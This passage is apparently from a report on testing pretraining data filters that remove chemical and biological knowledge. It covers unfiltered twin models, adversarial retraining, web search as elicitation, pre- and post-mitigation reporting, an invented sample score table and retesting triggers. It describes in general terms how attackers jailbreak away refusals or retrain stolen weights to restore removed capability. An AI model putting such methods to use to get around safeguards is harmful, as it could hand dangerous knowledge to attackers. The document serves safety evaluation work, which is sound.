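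Testing the intact model slightly underestimates the twin's capability, and the reduced model can be a poor substitute for a filtered one. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, the compute ratio on the unwanted subjects was 0.85 after ordinary filtering and 0.60 after removing the modules. The filtered models had learned from the unlabelled documents, but in the modular model much of that learning went into the removable modules. A developer who used the modular pair to judge an ordinary filter with the same labels would therefore overestimate how much capability the filter had removed.

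Deleting parameters can also make a model appear to have less knowledge of a subject than it does, because the deletion may give the subject's vocabulary extremely low probabilities. Shilov and colleagues therefore fitted a simple correction to the model's output probabilities before comparing losses.

### What retraining and search add

Adversarial fine-tuning shows how much effort an attacker needs to teach a filtered model more. Testing the model with search shows what it can do with facts it never learned. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the retrained gpt-oss's improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browsing tool, so testers who left out search would have missed much of what an attacker could gain.

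Testers should report the retraining budget both as an amount of text and as a share of pretraining. Roland and colleagues retrained every model on about 500,000 tokens for each removed subject. The retraining helped the larger models less, as the researchers expected, because it was a smaller share of their training. A developer that kept the budget fixed as its models grew from one generation to the next could mistake the smaller gain for an improvement in its filter.

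The training method also affects the result. O'Brien and colleagues retrained all the parameters in two of their attacks and only a small set of added weights in two others. In the token-level experiments, the researchers chose the learning rate that let each filtered model match its unfiltered counterpart in the fewest steps.

For search, an open-book test is easy to run, but it gives the model the right document and so doesn't test whether the model can find it. A live search engine does test this, but the model may find the answers to the test online. For their hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions and any page that included the hidden answer. Testers of a filtered model should block only the answers, as far as possible, so that the model can still look up the knowledge the filter removed.

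### FAR.AI's proposal for two results

Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI proposed in 2025 that companies report results from before and after mitigations. They surveyed what the leading developers had published by early that year.

| Developer and models | Before mitigations | After mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, o1 | Scores and methods | Scores and methods |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether a "low-refusal" version crossed thresholds | None |
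| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | A statement that refusals had increased, without rates |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence on CBRN risk, version unclear | The same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen | None | A brief test of compliance with harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 and R1 | None | None |

Google's omission mattered because the company let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 on any data, which made the refusals easy to remove. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute mostly tested models with their safeguards on, possibly because they couldn't get other versions. The survey predates the EU's code, so it is a poor guide to what companies report now.

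Bowen and colleagues had the same access problem when they tested four models, so they used the public WMDP chemistry questions. The scores are therefore a lower bound on what the models could do without refusals. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the same questions as open-ended requests. The fourth model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 55% of the chemistry questions correctly and complied with 10 to 15% of the unsafe requests.

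In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of this work, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) apply limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which they call arbitrary. Under those limits, o1 looks suitable for controlled access, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards, and Claude and Gemini might be safe even with broader access. If the accuracy limit were 80%, none of the four models would be too capable.

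The conclusion about Claude and Gemini would be too hasty for a filtered model. A filtered model could score 55% because it is weak or because it is strong but lacks some knowledge, and retraining or search might easily add the five points between that score and the limit.

Reporting two results would therefore not be enough. In the invented example, a company that followed the proposal's definitions would report 38% without refusals and 6% for the product. Those numbers would also fit a model trained without a filter, or a filtered model whose lost ability an attacker could restore in a day.

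Another part of the full proposal could fill the gap: Bowen and colleagues want companies to show that attackers can't easily get around their mitigations, including through fine-tuning services or direct access to the weights. They had refusals and content filters in mind, but a company could apply the same requirement to a data filter by reporting the attacker score. It would need to add an estimate of the twin score only if it claimed the filter had lowered the model's capability, or planned to rely on the same filter for a later model.

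### A sample report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist, developed with advice from 23 experts, for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. It covers the exact model version, the mitigations active during the test, the elicitation methods, the uncertainty in the scores, and results under other conditions. The checklist suits a filtered model if the developer lists the data filter among the active mitigations.

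The table applies these items to the invented example, in which the developer has a real twin, the threshold is 50%, and the released product is a closed model without web search. The retraining budget is also invented.

| Model version | Tools | Retraining | Attacker represented | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered twin, no refusals | None | None | A thief who steals the twin | 62% |
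| Filtered model, no refusals | None | None | A user whose jailbreak gets past every refusal | 38% |
| Filtered model, no refusals | None | 300 million tokens of removed documents | A thief with the filtered weights and equally good data | 46% |
| Filtered model, no refusals | Web search | None | A thief who connects the filtered weights to a search engine | 54% |
| Released product, all safeguards on | None | None | An ordinary user without a jailbreak | 6% |

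The developer could put its conclusions below the table:

> The filtered model's highest score is 54%, which is over the threshold. This is a lower bound, because testers have not combined retraining with search. The filter lowered the model's unaided score from 62% to 38%. Every score for the filtered model already includes this effect, so the risk estimate does not subtract it again. Refusals and monitoring lower the score further, from 38% to 6%, but they would not stop someone who stole the model.

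Each score also needs a margin of error. With 1,000 tasks, the margin from chance alone is about 3 points either way, so the 54% score is above the threshold. With 200 tasks, the margin would be about 7 points, and the developer couldn't tell whether the score was above the threshold.

A developer without a twin would replace the 62% with an estimate and name the method, for example "55 to 70%, projected from three small pairs". The method matters because retraining can give too low an estimate. If the score had levelled off at 46% during retraining, a developer without a twin might have taken 46% as the twin's score and estimated the filter's effect at 8 points instead of 24.

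McCaslin and colleagues also want reports to state which results would disprove their conclusions, and whether the developer set those conditions in advance. A developer that claims its filter still works after retraining could specify how much text the model must be retrained on without crossing the threshold.

### When to test again

A report like this is valid only for the attackers it describes. It may no longer hold after a change that gives those attackers new methods or lets many more people use a method that once required theft.

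| Change | What it gives attackers | What to measure again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search or document upload | A way for ordinary users to supply missing facts | The product with the new tool, with and without refusals |
| Fine-tuning access | Retraining without stealing the weights | The score after retraining through the service |
| Release of the weights | Every method, permanently | Retraining and search together, with the largest plausible budget |
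| New training on related subjects | A model that may have regained removed knowledge | The refusal-free score, then the attacker scores |
| Leak of the removed documents, or wider access to the twin | Better retraining data | The score after retraining on that data |
| A larger model with the same filter | A model on which the filter's effect is unknown | All the scores, with new small pairs if there is no twin |

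In the example, adding search to the product might leave the highest score at 54%, but an attacker would then need only a jailbreak, rather than stolen weights, to reach it. The developer should therefore update the report even if no score changes, and should finish the new tests before users get the change.

A quick check may be enough, instead of the full set of tests, after an update on subjects unrelated to the filtered content. In *Deep Ignorance*, retraining the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text left their biology scores unchanged.

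### The danger of building the twin

One objection to an unfiltered twin is that it is dangerous and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues consider a similar objection to making refusal-free variants outside a company's normal training process. They reply that the company can manage the risk with strong security and restricted access.

That reply is weaker for a twin, which has knowledge that the filtered model lacks, than for a refusal-free variant, which adds little to what a thief could get from the ordinary weights. It is better to avoid building a full-size twin and use small pairs, which are much less dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model along with the filtered ones, noting that their models were weaker than existing open-weight models.

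Training a full-size copy on the removed documents creates a dangerous model, at least for a time. This is easier to justify before the developer publishes the weights, because attackers could make a similar copy afterwards and the developer needs the result while it can still cancel the release. The developer can do the work in a secure facility and delete the copy after testing. The case is weaker for a closed model, and testing pairs of small models may be enough. If the filtered model is already over the threshold, as in the example, the developer can skip the restored copy unless it needs to know how well the filter works.

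### The danger of publishing what was removed

A detailed report could also help attackers. They would know what to collect if it listed the removed documents, and how to use that material if it described the retraining precisely. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text they had filtered out for this reason. Wallace and colleagues described their attack on gpt-oss only in general terms and didn't release the retrained model.

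Most of what readers need is less sensitive. A developer can publish the broad subjects it filtered, the share of the data it removed, the filter's error rates on a test sample, and the scores before and after retraining. The developer can give the keywords, document lists and training recipe to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the report then include a statement from that body. If even the scores are too sensitive to publish, Bowen and colleagues would accept a public statement of whether the model crossed each threshold, with the details going to a government institute.

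Outside researchers can't check a filter they know only in outline, so they must trust a reviewer who has seen more. The reviewer's statement should therefore cover the points that most affect a filtered model's score: whether the testers retrained the model on the removed documents, how much text they used, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.
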